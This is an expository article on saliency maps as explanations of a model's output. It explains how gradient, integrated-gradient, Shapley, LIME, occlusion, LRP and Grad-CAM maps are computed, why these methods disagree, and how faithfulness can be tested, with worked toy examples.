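# Saliency maps as explanations of a model's output: what they claim and how to test whether they can be trusted

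## What a saliency map is and what its reader takes it to say

A saliency map is an array of numbers, one for each feature of a machine-learning model's input. A larger number marks a feature that mattered more to one particular output. The features may be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a sentence or the columns of a table. People usually view the numbers as a heatmap, with colours laid over the photograph or shading behind the words. Saliency maps are also called attribution maps, sensitivity maps or feature relevance.

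People use saliency maps because deep neural networks have millions of parameters, and nobody can trace their decisions by hand. In *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) retell the case of a classifier for wolves and huskies that labelled an animal a wolf solely because there was snow behind it. A saliency map that highlighted the snow would have revealed this.

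### From features to a score

A classifier is a function. It takes an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, one number per feature, and returns one number for each class. The raw number for class $c$ is the logit, $S_c(x)$. Logits can take any value, and a last step, the softmax function, turns them into probabilities:

$$P_c(x) = \frac{e^{S_c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{S_k(x)}}$$

A class's probability can rise just because the logits of other classes fall. If three classes have logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Lowering the middle logit from 1 to −1 raises the first class's probability to 0.84. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, encountered this problem when they generated images to score highly for a chosen class, so they maximised the class's logit instead of its probability. They also based their saliency maps on the logit.

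The gradient of $S_c$ at $x$ is the list of its partial derivatives, $\partial S_c / \partial x_i$. Each is a rate, namely how fast the logit rises or falls as feature $i$ increases slightly and everything else stays put. If the derivative for some pixel is 3, brightening that pixel by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.03. Taken together, the derivatives give a linear approximation to the model,

$$S_c(x') \approx S_c(x) + \sum_i \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}\,(x'_i - x_i),$$

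which is good only for inputs $x'$ close to $x$. For a neural network the whole gradient takes one backward pass (backpropagation, the procedure that also serves to adjust the weights in training), so it is very cheap to compute.

### Explaining one output

Outcome interpretation means explaining one output of a model for one input. Formally, an interpreter is a function $g$ that takes an input $x$, a target output $c$ and a model $f$, and returns one score per feature:

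$$g(x, c, f) = (R_1, \dots, R_d)$$

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, define a saliency map for an image as a score between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The definition doesn't specify what the scores must measure, and most of the problems with saliency maps arise from this omission.

Guidotti and colleagues place this task among four ways of opening a black box. Model explanation means finding a comprehensible predictor, such as a decision tree, that imitates the model on all inputs. Outcome explanation means finding the reasons for only a single prediction. Inspection produces a picture of some aspect of the model's behaviour, such as a curve showing how predictions change as one input varies. Transparent box design means training a comprehensible model from the start instead of using a black box.

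Their formal definition of outcome explanation requires more than the function $g$ above. It requires a comprehensible local predictor that imitates the model, and a way to derive the explanation from that predictor. The gradient loosely meets this definition, since the linear approximation is a small predictor and its slopes are the explanation. Many other maps have no such predictor, so nobody can compute what Guidotti and colleagues call fidelity, the rate at which the explanation's own predictions agree with the model's.

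The case for explaining single outputs goes back at least to Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*. Methods of the time ranked features by their usefulness over a whole dataset, which can hide what happens at any one point. One of their demonstrations uses 150 iris flowers with four measurements each, and a classifier that separates *Iris versicolor* from two other species. Petal size matters most throughout. But the gradients for individual flowers point in opposite directions: a *setosa* is not a *versicolor* because its petals are smaller, and a *virginica* is not one because its petals are larger. An average over the dataset could cancel the two out. (The classifier in this demonstration had no usable gradient, so Baehrens and colleagues fitted a smooth stand-in to its answers and differentiated that. The explanation is, strictly,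 an explanation of the stand-in.)

Simonyan and colleagues applied the idea to a deep network with 1,000 image classes. They computed the gradient of the logit and kept only its absolute size at each pixel, not its sign. They explained that the bright pixels are the ones that need to change least to affect the score most. They also expected these pixels to correspond to the object's location, which is a different claim and a guess, though a reasonable one. They entered the maps in a 2013 object-localisation contest and had an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which, unlike their method, was trained on location labels. They acknowledged that a map might highlight only the most discriminative part of an object, and used colour segmentation to extend the bright area over the rest.

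### Five readings of a bright region

Suppose a map is bright over one region of a photograph. A reader could take this to mean any of the following:

- Sensitivity: if this region changed a little, the output would change.
- Contribution: this region added so much to the score.
- Sufficiency: this region alone would produce the output.
- Necessity: without this region the output would fall.
- Location: this is where the object is.

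Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, use a car detector to explain the difference between sensitivity and contribution. The gradient shows what would make the image more or less of a car. Answering the more basic question of what makes it a car in the first place requires dividing the score itself among the pixels. This division needs a zero point, so the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* states that readers must always interpret contributions relative to a baseline, a reference input such as a plain grey image that represents the absence of the features.

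For sufficiency and necessity, *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) offers exact definitions, prompted by the complaint that the meaning of many importance scores is ambiguous. Keep the features in a set $S$ as they are, fill in all the others with values from some reference distribution, and call the average output $f_S(x)$. Write $S^c$ for all the features outside $S$, and $f_\emptyset$ for the average output when nothing is kept. Then, for a tolerance $\epsilon$,

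$$S \text{ is sufficient if } |f(x) - f_S(x)| \le \epsilon, \qquad S \text{ is necessary if } |f_{S^c}(x) - f_\emptyset| \le \epsilon.$$

Necessity in this sense is strict, because removing $S$ has to bring the output all the way down to its uninformed level. In the looser everyday version, any clear drop in the output counts as a sign that the removed part mattered. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), for example, Zeiler and Fergus covered portions of an image and recorded how the classifier's output changed.

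In logic, "x is necessary for y" means the same as "y is sufficient for x". *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) points out that this equivalence does not hold for causes. The probability that x is a sufficient cause of y is the probability that introducing x would have brought y about, given that both are absent. The probability that x is a necessary cause of y is the probability that y would not have occurred without x, given that both are present.

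An invented classifier, simple enough to work by hand, shows how far apart the readings can get. Take a photograph of a goldfinch in front of a thistle. Let $h$, $w$ and $t$ stand for the head, the wing and the thistle, each equal to 1 in the photograph and 0 when blanked out, and let the logit for "goldfinch" be

$$S = 10 \cdot \min(1,\, h + w) + t.$$

The formula gives 10 points if the photograph shows the head, the wing or both, and 1 more if it shows the thistle. The tail is not in the formula. The complete photograph scores 11 and a blank one scores 0.

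| Region | Slope at the photograph | Share of the 11 points | Score with this region alone | Drop when only this region goes | On the bird? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | yes |
| Wing | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | yes |
| Tail | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Thistle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | no |

A heatmap of the slopes highlights only the thistle, while a heatmap of the shares highlights the head and the wing, which split their ten points evenly because they play the same part in the formula. The head is sufficient, within a tolerance of one point, yet removing it doesn't change the score. The head and wing together are necessary, since removing both drops the score to 1, even though each has a slope of zero. If a reader wants to know where the bird is, none of these numbers helps them locate its tail.

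*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations* shows that a region that stays sufficient whatever else one adds to it must share at least one feature with every necessary region, provided the tolerance is less than half the gap between $f(x)$ and $f_\emptyset$. Here, every necessary region must therefore include both the head and the wing.

Real networks behave like this too. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) show a goldfinch photograph with three different regions, each of which is enough on its own for an image classifier to answer "goldfinch" confidently. A single saliency map does not reveal this. They also divided each of the 50,000 validation images in ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, into 49 patches and searched for the smallest groups of patches that preserved at least 90% of the classifier's confidence when the rest of the image was blank or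 heavily blurred. For 80% of the images, ten patches or fewer were enough, which is about a fifth of the area. Some images had several such groups. When the patches were chosen using heatmaps from two existing methods, Grad-CAM and I-GOS, ten were enough for only about half of the images. So for roughly three images in ten, a small region was enough, but the brightest part of the heatmap did not identify it.

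Whether two saliency maps disagree depends on what brightness is taken to mean. Thakur and Fischmeister (2020), in *A generalizable saliency map-based interpretation of model outcome*, print two maps of the same broccoli photograph whose bright regions do not overlap, and treat this as a contradiction. They have a point if bright means necessary in the strict sense, but if it means sufficient, both maps may be right, because either region might be enough on its own to produce the model's output.

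A deeper problem with giving each feature one number is that a feature's effect can depend on other features. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, observe that work on heatmaps tends to assume that the parts of an input contribute independently, though they do not endorse it. The assumption fails for the goldfinch formula, where the head adds ten points when the wing is hidden and none when the wing is visible, so no single score for the head can record both facts.

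### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg are mainly concerned with the distinction between plausibility, which is how convincing an interpretation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. This distinction applies to all five readings. In practice, a saliency map is faithful to the degree that its scores reflect how the model behaves on the input. Its faithfulness also depends on how it is read. The map that highlights only the thistle is a perfectly faithful record of sensitivity but a very unfaithful record of contribution.

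A convincing picture is not evidence of faithfulness, because a person judging the map by eye compares it with their own idea of what ought to matter. They need the map because they don't already know what matters to the model. Suppose one procedure faithfully reports on a classifier that uses the bird, and another outlines birds regardless of the classifier. Both highlight the goldfinch, so a reader can't tell from the picture which procedure is faithful. Judging by eye can also lead a reader to reject a faithful map. A faithful map of the wolf classifier is bright on the snow, and a reader who discards odd-looking maps would discard the one that exposed the problem.

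*Saliency Maps* gives an example in which a network labels a photograph of a dog with a book as "greyhound", with a probability of 35%. Two gradient-based methods mark the dog and some areas around the book, while Grad-CAM marks only the book. The chapter calls the Grad-CAM result nonsensical, which may well be right, but it also notes that there is no ground truth to check an explanation against. The reader can't tell from the heatmap alone whether Grad-CAM went wrong or the network relied on something near the book.

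A saliency map can help people without being faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system for text that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon get better at spotting the model's mistakes, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. They worry most about cases where, for example, a judge sees a prediction about reoffending with an explanation and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. In such cases, an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue.

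Faithfulness is a matter of degree. Any interpretation approximates the model and so loses information, and a determined critic can always find inputs where it misleads. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to ask how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs.

Yang and colleagues have evidence that readers do in fact measure maps against their own expectations. Participants guessed which of two labels a network had given to each of 89 images, 59 of which the network had got wrong. One group saw saliency maps and another did not. In a separate experiment, people marked the regions they themselves thought important for each label. The theory is that a reader begins with a guess about the label and shifts towards whichever label's hand-drawn region looks more like the map:

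$$P(c \mid e, x) \propto p(e \mid c, x)\, P(c \mid x)$$

Here $e$ is the map, $P(c \mid x)$ is the guess without it, and $p(e \mid c, x)$ falls exponentially as the map departs from the average drawing for class $c$. With one free parameter, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.86 with participants' answers. A reader who works this way is judging the map's plausibility, meaning whether it matches what they would have marked.

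Readers can also misread a faithful map. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) shaded the words of 150 sentences at random and asked 50 crowdworkers to rate how important a given word had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. Only the shading carried any information, but other features also affected the 7,500 ratings. For example, short words got lower ratings, and words in short sentences got higher ones. A follow-up with 100 laypeople, *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023), found that the words next to the rated one also influence its rating. When Schuff and colleagues replaced the shading with bar charts, the effect of word length went away.

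## How the maps are computed and why methods disagree

A saliency map assigns scores to tens of thousands of pixels to explain a single number, such as a classifier's logit for "goldfinch". Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, point out that this problem has as many unknowns as there are features but only one prediction to constrain them, so infinitely many maps fit. Each method adds its own assumptions to select one map. In the formulas below, $f(x)$ is the output to explain, usually one class's logit, $R_i$ is the score for feature $i$, and $b$ is the baseline.

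### Gradients

The plain gradient, $R_i = \partial f / \partial x_i$, measures how sensitive the output is to each input value. A colour photograph has three derivatives at each pixel, one per colour channel, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest in absolute value. The method leaves few choices beyond how to merge the channels and whether to keep the signs.

The gradient runs into trouble with the simplest possible model. If $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$ plus a constant, the gradient is $w$ for every photograph. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, object that a map which never changes with the image can't show what is salient in this one. They consider deletion instead: multiply each pixel by a mask value $m_i$, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 blackens it, and differentiate with respect to the mask at $m = 1$. The result is

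$$R_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i},$$

which goes by the name of gradient × input. For the linear model it comes to $w_i x_i$, exactly what the pixel adds to the score.

Both versions break down where a function has gone flat. Most networks contain many copies of the function $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, and Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, build a one-feature example from it:

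$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x).$$

The output climbs from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays there. At $x = 2$ the slope is 0, so the gradient and gradient × input both give the feature a score of 0, even though the whole output comes from this one feature. This effect is called saturation, and it also explains why the goldfinch's head and wing had slopes of zero.

SmoothGrad, a popular refinement, averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input. This makes the maps cleaner, but the user has to choose how much noise to add and how many copies to average. With mild noise around $x = 2$, every copy stays on the flat stretch, so the averaged gradient is still zero.

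### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues get around the flat stretch by collecting gradients along the way from the baseline to the input. Their method, integrated gradients, follows the straight line between the two:

$$R_i = (x_i - b_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(b + \alpha (x - b)\big)\, d\alpha.$$

With a baseline of 0, the path in the example runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the integral is 1/2. Multiplying by $x - b = 2$ gives 1, which is the full rise in the output.

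The scores add up like this for any network with usable gradients. By the chain rule, the speed at which $f$ changes along the path is the sum, over all features, of the slope times $x_i - b_i$. Integrating that speed from one end to the other gives the total change, and so

$$\sum_i R_i = f(x) - f(b).$$

This property is completeness, and it makes the map one of contribution.

A computer approximates the integral with a sum over small steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the right value, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise developers to check that the scores add up to that value. The check takes little compute, but it only detects errors in approximating the integral. The choices of baseline and path matter more than these errors.

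The method also helped researchers find a flaw in a network that predicted whether molecules would act on a biological target. Atoms with different neighbours received identical scores because the architecture did not fully combine the information about atoms with the information about pairs of atoms.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among players. Here the players are features. Imagine that they enter one at a time in random order, and note how far the output moves when feature $i$ comes in. The average movement over all possible orders is its score. If $f_S(x)$ is again the average output when only the features in $S$ keep their values, then

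$$R_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!} \big[ f_{S \cup \{i\}}(x) - f_S(x) \big],$$

where the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ enter before $i$. The goldfinch's shares of the 11 points are Shapley values. Whichever of the head and the wing enters first collects ten points and the other collects nothing, so each averages five.

A set of $d$ features has $2^d$ subsets, so exact computation is generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a family of approximations that need far fewer evaluations.

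Shapley values depend on how the user defines a feature's absence. Lundberg and Lee define $f_S$ as the model's expected output given only the features in $S$. This is hard to compute, so in practice they often assume that features are independent and fill in the missing ones with values drawn from the whole dataset. When features are correlated, the two approaches give different scores. Suppose a model computes $f = x_1$ and never reads a second feature, $x_2$, which is always a copy of $x_1$. Both features equal 1 in this input and average 0 in the data. Filling in missing features independently gives scores of $(1, 0)$. Using the expected output given only the known features gives $(1/2, 1/2)$, because knowing $x_2$ is enough to know $x_1$. For a lender's model that reads an applicant's postcode but not their race, this choice could decide whether race appears on the map. Sarpong and Commey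 (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, say it is often the most consequential choice in the calculation.

### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a small linear model around the input and reports its coefficients. As Lundberg and Lee describe the procedure for images, it starts by dividing the photograph into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It then makes many copies in which random patches give way to the average of the surrounding pixels, and runs the classifier on each. Last, it looks for the linear function $g$ that best predicts the outputs from the list of patches present:

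$$\arg\min_{g}\; L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g).$$

$L$ is the squared error, weighted by $\pi_x$ so that copies closer to the original count for more, and $\Omega$ penalizes complexity. A patch's coefficient is how much the stand-in model's output changes when the patch is present. LIME doesn't need access to the network's internals, but the user has to choose the patches, the filling, the number of copies, the weights and the penalty.

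Lundberg and Lee noticed that this is nearly a recipe for Shapley values. With $M$ patches, of which $|z|$ are present in a given copy, dropping the penalty and using the weights

$$\pi(z) = \frac{M - 1}{\binom{M}{|z|}\,|z|\,(M - |z|)}$$

makes the regression return Shapley values exactly. The weight becomes infinite for the complete image and the blank one, which forces $g$ to match the model at both ends. They named this version Kernel SHAP. LIME's own weights are heuristic, and its coefficients need not add up to anything in particular.

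### Occlusion and learned masks

Occlusion, the procedure of Zeiler and Fergus, covers one region at a time and records the drop:

$$R_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with region } i \text{ replaced}).$$

Occlusion measures whether a region is necessary, in the everyday sense, for the model's output. The user chooses the size of the region and what replaces it. Because occlusion removes one region at a time, it misses duplicated evidence, such as the goldfinch's head and wing.

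Fong and Vedaldi let an optimiser search for the regions. Their mask $m$ has a value between 0 (delete) and 1 (keep) for every pixel, and $\Phi(x; m)$ is the photograph after the deletion. One version, the deletion game, looks for the smallest deletion that destroys the score:

$$m^* = \arg\min_m\; \lambda \,\lVert 1 - m \rVert_1 + f(\Phi(x; m)).$$

The first term grows with the deleted area, the second is the score that remains after deletion, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the area relative to the score. The preservation game reverses this and looks for the smallest region that keeps the score high, by minimising $\lambda \lVert m \rVert_1 - f(\Phi(x; m))$. Deletion therefore searches for regions that are necessary for a high score, and preservation for regions that are sufficient.

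An optimiser can lower the score without removing the evidence. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, the mask formed intricate swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, it added sharp, unnatural marks to the sky and left the pole it should have deleted. Networks respond erratically to patterns like these, which never occur in photographs. To suppress them, they optimised a coarse mask of 28 × 28 cells, penalised ragged outlines, shifted the image slightly at random and deleted with blur instead of a flat colour. The results look more sensible, but each remedy adds a setting that affects the map. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) removes one of these settings, $\lambda$, by fixing the mask's area in advance and finding the mask of that size that gives the highest output. Since every image needs its own search, some researchers instead train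 a separate network to produce maps for all classes in a single pass.

Anyone can test a learned mask directly by covering the region it highlights. In a photograph of a truck, a competing method highlighted the back bumper. When Fong and Vedaldi covered the bumper, the probability of "truck" rose from 0.717 to 0.850, whereas covering a box based on their own mask cut it sharply. The bumper result is more informative, because their mask had been optimised to lower this probability and was therefore bound to do well.

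### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the score at the output and hands it back through the network one layer at a time. Every layer passes on as much as it receives, so the total at the pixels equals $f(x)$. The simplest rule splits a neuron's relevance in proportion to what each of its inputs contributed. If neuron $i$ has activation $a_i$ and feeds neuron $j$ through a weight $w_{ij}$, then

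$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{k} a_{k} w_{kj}}\, R_j.$$

Practitioners add a small constant $\epsilon$ to the denominator to avoid dividing by nearly zero. They often use different rules for different layers, and choosing these rules is the user's main decision. DeepLIFT, a closely related method, propagates differences from a reference input, so it also needs a baseline.

Like integrated gradients, LRP answers a question about contribution, but it gives the answer for one particular wiring. Sundararajan and colleagues construct two small networks:

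$$\text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

Both networks compute the same function and return 1 at $(3, 1)$. In the first, the last neuron receives 3 and −1, and the proportional rule gives the features $(1.5, -0.5)$. In the second, it receives 2 and −1, and the rule gives $(2, -1)$. Integrated gradients give $(1.5, -0.5)$ for both. Sundararajan and colleagues count this against LRP, because training might produce either version by chance. Someone who wants to know how a particular network computed its output may object less.

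LRP can also differ less from gradient methods than its procedure suggests. Wang and colleagues report that, numerical stability aside, the $\epsilon$ version of LRP equals gradient × input up to a scaling factor. Sarpong and Commey state the result for ReLU networks without bias terms, which are constants such as the −1 above.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM does not score pixels at all in the first instance. A convolutional network's layers consist of feature maps, grids in which each cell records how strongly one pattern is present at one place. In *Grad-CAM* (2016), Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues take the last convolutional layer, on the grounds that it offers the best compromise between meaningful patterns and spatial detail. For each of its feature maps $A^k$, with $Z$ cells, they average the gradient of the class's logit:

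$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad R_{ij} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

The average measures how much the class depends on the pattern, and the weighted sum shows where the patterns that favour the class are. The final ReLU discards negative evidence, which Selvaraju and colleagues think is likely to belong to other classes.

In one kind of network this is an exact account. If the network averages each feature map and adds up the averages with fixed weights $w_k$ to get the logit, one can swap the order of the sums:

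$$f = \sum_k w_k \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}.$$

Each location then has a literal share of the logit. In other networks more layers follow, Grad-CAM replaces them with a linear approximation, and saturation can return. The grid is also coarse, 14 × 14 cells for the networks in their paper. Enlarging it to the size of the photograph produces the familiar soft blobs, whose edges are a product of the enlargement. (Selvaraju and colleagues sharpen them by multiplying in a map from guided backpropagation, a modified gradient.)

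The user's main choice is the layer, but the method now has many variants. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers, most of which keep the weighted sum and change the weights, the layer or the way of evaluating the map. Score-CAM, for example, masks the photograph with each feature map in turn and uses the resulting class score as the weight, while Ablation-CAM removes a feature map and measures the effect. Transformers have no such feature maps, so some methods, such as attention rollout, follow the attention weights instead.

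### Two features under four methods

Two small functions show how much methods can disagree even when each works as designed. For features that are 0 or 1, $x_1 x_2$ is AND, which equals 1 only if both features are 1, and $x_1 + x_2 - x_1 x_2$ is OR, which equals 1 if at least one feature is 1. Both functions equal 0 at the baseline $(0, 0)$ and 1 at the input $(1, 1)$.

| Function | Gradient | Occlusion | Integrated gradients | Shapley values |
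|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| OR | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |

The slope of AND in the first feature is $x_2$, which is 1 at the input and averages 1/2 along the path from the baseline. The slope of OR is $1 - x_2$, which is 0 at the input and also averages 1/2 along the path. Occluding either feature changes AND from 1 to 0 but leaves OR at 1. When the features are added in random order, AND becomes 1 when the second is added and OR becomes 1 when the first is added, and each feature is first half the time.

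The gradient and occlusion scores differ between the two functions, but they add up to 2 for one and 0 for the other, even though the output rose by 1 in both cases. The scores in the other two columns correctly add up to 1, but they are the same for a model that needs both features as for a model that needs only one of them.

LIME's result depends on how its regression weights the inputs, a setting that few readers of a LIME map ever see. If all four combinations of present and absent features count equally, the coefficients are $(1/2, 1/2)$ for both functions. If the weights fall off so steeply that the blank input hardly counts, the coefficients approach $(1, 1)$ for AND and $(0, 0)$ for OR, as with occlusion. Learned masks give yet another kind of answer. For small $\lambda$, the deletion game removes either one of the features from AND and both from OR, while the preservation game keeps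 both for AND and either one for OR.

### The case for axioms

It is tempting to settle the matter by experiment. Sundararajan and colleagues doubted that this would work. One can vary the top-scoring pixels at random and measure the drop, but the altered photograph resembles nothing in the training data, and the score may fall for that reason alone. One can check whether the map stays inside a box drawn around the object, but a model may legitimately use the surroundings. Every test they could think of left them unable to tell a misbehaving method from a misbehaving model or an artifact of the altered data. So they turned to axioms, properties that any acceptable division of credit should have:

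- Completeness: the scores sum to $f(x) - f(b)$.
- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score. A feature on which the function doesn't depend gets zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same map.
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, so is its map.
- Symmetry: two features that play the same role, with equal values in the input and in the baseline, get equal scores.

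Saturation is a failure of sensitivity, and the pair of small networks shows that LRP fails implementation invariance. Sarpong and Commey find the axiomatic approach attractive because "integrated gradients satisfy completeness" is a theorem that holds for every dataset and architecture, unlike a benchmark result. If the axioms are strong enough, only one method satisfies them all, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) describes this as the best case, in which the axioms characterise the method.

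Shapley's theorem is the best-known result of this kind. Given the outputs $f_S$ for all subsets, his formula is the only one that satisfies completeness, symmetry, linearity and the rule that a feature which never changes the output gets zero. The two functions in the table show why. For AND, the features are interchangeable and must share a total of 1, so symmetry and completeness force 1/2 each. OR is $x_1$ plus $x_2$ minus AND. The functions $x_1$ and $x_2$ each depend on only one feature, which must get all the credit. Linearity then forces $1 - 1/2 = 1/2$ for each feature in OR. The general proof works the same way, because any assignment of outputs to subsets, after subtracting the blank input's output, is a weighted sum of functions that equal 1 when all the features in a particular set are present and 0 otherwise.

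Lundberg and Lee reach the same formula from a different list of requirements. One is consistency, which means that a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature's effect grows or stays the same in every combination of other features. They conclude that any additive method not based on Shapley values violates either consistency or the requirement that scores add up to the output.

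Integrated gradients also have a uniqueness theorem. Among methods that integrate gradients along a single path, the straight line is the only path that always respects symmetry. But integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$, integrated gradients give all the credit to the first feature, since it is the smaller one all along the path, while Shapley values give each feature 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result over the other seems somewhat subjective. Each uniqueness result holds only after some choices are fixed (the restriction to path methods for integrated gradients, the meaning of absence for Shapley values). Wang and colleagues add that the axioms, while desirable, may not be sufficient for a meaningful explanation. The table supports this concern, since the two methods with the strongest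 axiomatic support, integrated gradients and Shapley values, are the two that don't distinguish AND from OR.

### How the baseline changes the map

A complete map divides the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline, so changing the baseline can change the map even when the model and its prediction stay the same. Sarpong and Commey keep AND at the input $(1, 1)$ and move the baseline from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 0)$. Integrated gradients then give $(0, 1)$ instead of $(1/2, 1/2)$, because only the second feature still differs from the baseline. For OR, the same move gives $(0, 0)$, because the output is 1 at both the baseline and the input.

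Changing the point of comparison can also flip the sign of a score. Suppose a linear credit model adds one point for every thousand dollars of income, and an applicant earns $40,000 in a population that averages $50,000. Income contributes +40 points compared with having no income, but −10 compared with the average applicant, and a chart of the scores from the second comparison would show income as a reason for refusal.

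In images the usual baseline is black. The factor $x_i - b_i$ in the formula for integrated gradients then gives every black pixel, such as those in a black cat's fur, a score of exactly zero, however much the classifier relies on it. A white baseline would do the same to white pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that gives an output near zero, so that readers can take the map as a division of the output itself, and that conveys a complete absence of signal. The second condition is needed because an image can meet the first and still contain signal. For example, a photograph of a microscope, with tiny adversarial changes, can give an output of zero for "elephant", and a map computed from it would partly reflect the microscope. Sundararajan and colleagues also accept random noise as an image without signal, but they prefer black because it gives maps with cleaner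 edges, which is a reason based on how the maps look. For text they use a vector of zeros, which corresponds to no actual word.

Occlusion, LIME and learned masks also depend on what replaces the hidden part of the image, such as a grey square, a blur or a patch of noise. Fong and Vedaldi found that flat colours and noise caused artifacts more easily than blur did.

### How often methods disagree in practice

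The most cited evidence comes from *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), for which Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. The interviewees compared results by looking at the most important features, their order and their signs. All but one thought the raw numbers from different methods could not be compared.

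Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top $k$ features that two maps have in common:

$$\frac{|\text{top}_k(A) \cap \text{top}_k(B)|}{k}.$$

Rank agreement also requires a shared feature to have the same position in both lists, sign agreement requires it to have the same sign, and signed rank agreement requires both. The remaining two measures, rank correlation and the share of feature pairs in the same order, compare whole rankings. The researchers applied six methods (gradient, gradient × input, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, LIME and Kernel SHAP) to models trained on photographs, a collection of news texts and two tables of data.

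One table, COMPAS, has seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on multiple defendants, meaning that one method tended to rank low the features that the other ranked high. Feature agreement was somewhat better, but this was almost guaranteed because any two top-five lists drawn from seven features share at least three, and random lists would score 0.71 on average. On the news texts, where the comparison used the top 11 words, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1.

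For photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the unit of analysis matters, since the first pair scored whole patches and the second pair scored single pixels. They may be right, but the two pairs also use different methods, so we can't tell from these correlations whether the units or the methods caused the difference.

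On tabular data, Krishna and colleagues found that the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. This held for every model they tried, including logistic regression, which is simple enough to understand from its weights. In logistic regression, the gradient ranks features by $w_i$, and gradient × input ranks them by $w_i x_i$. If an applicant has a heavily weighted feature whose value is near zero, the two methods will rank the features differently, and both rankings will be correct. At least part of the disagreement they measured is therefore the difference between sensitivity and contribution, rather than the "differently false explanations" that they speculate more complex models cause methods to produce.

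They also asked 25 people, about half of them from universities, to choose between conflicting explanations of the COMPAS network. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP 66.7% of the times it was offered and gradient × input 7.0%. About a third of the reasons cited a method's theory or publication date, and another third cited a match with intuition, which is again plausibility. The paper's headline figure is that 86% of responses relied on arbitrary heuristics or showed no idea how to resolve disagreements. That figure comes from the 14 participants who reported meeting the problem in their own work. Seven of them had personal rules of thumb, five had no answer, and only two proposed measuring faithfulness.

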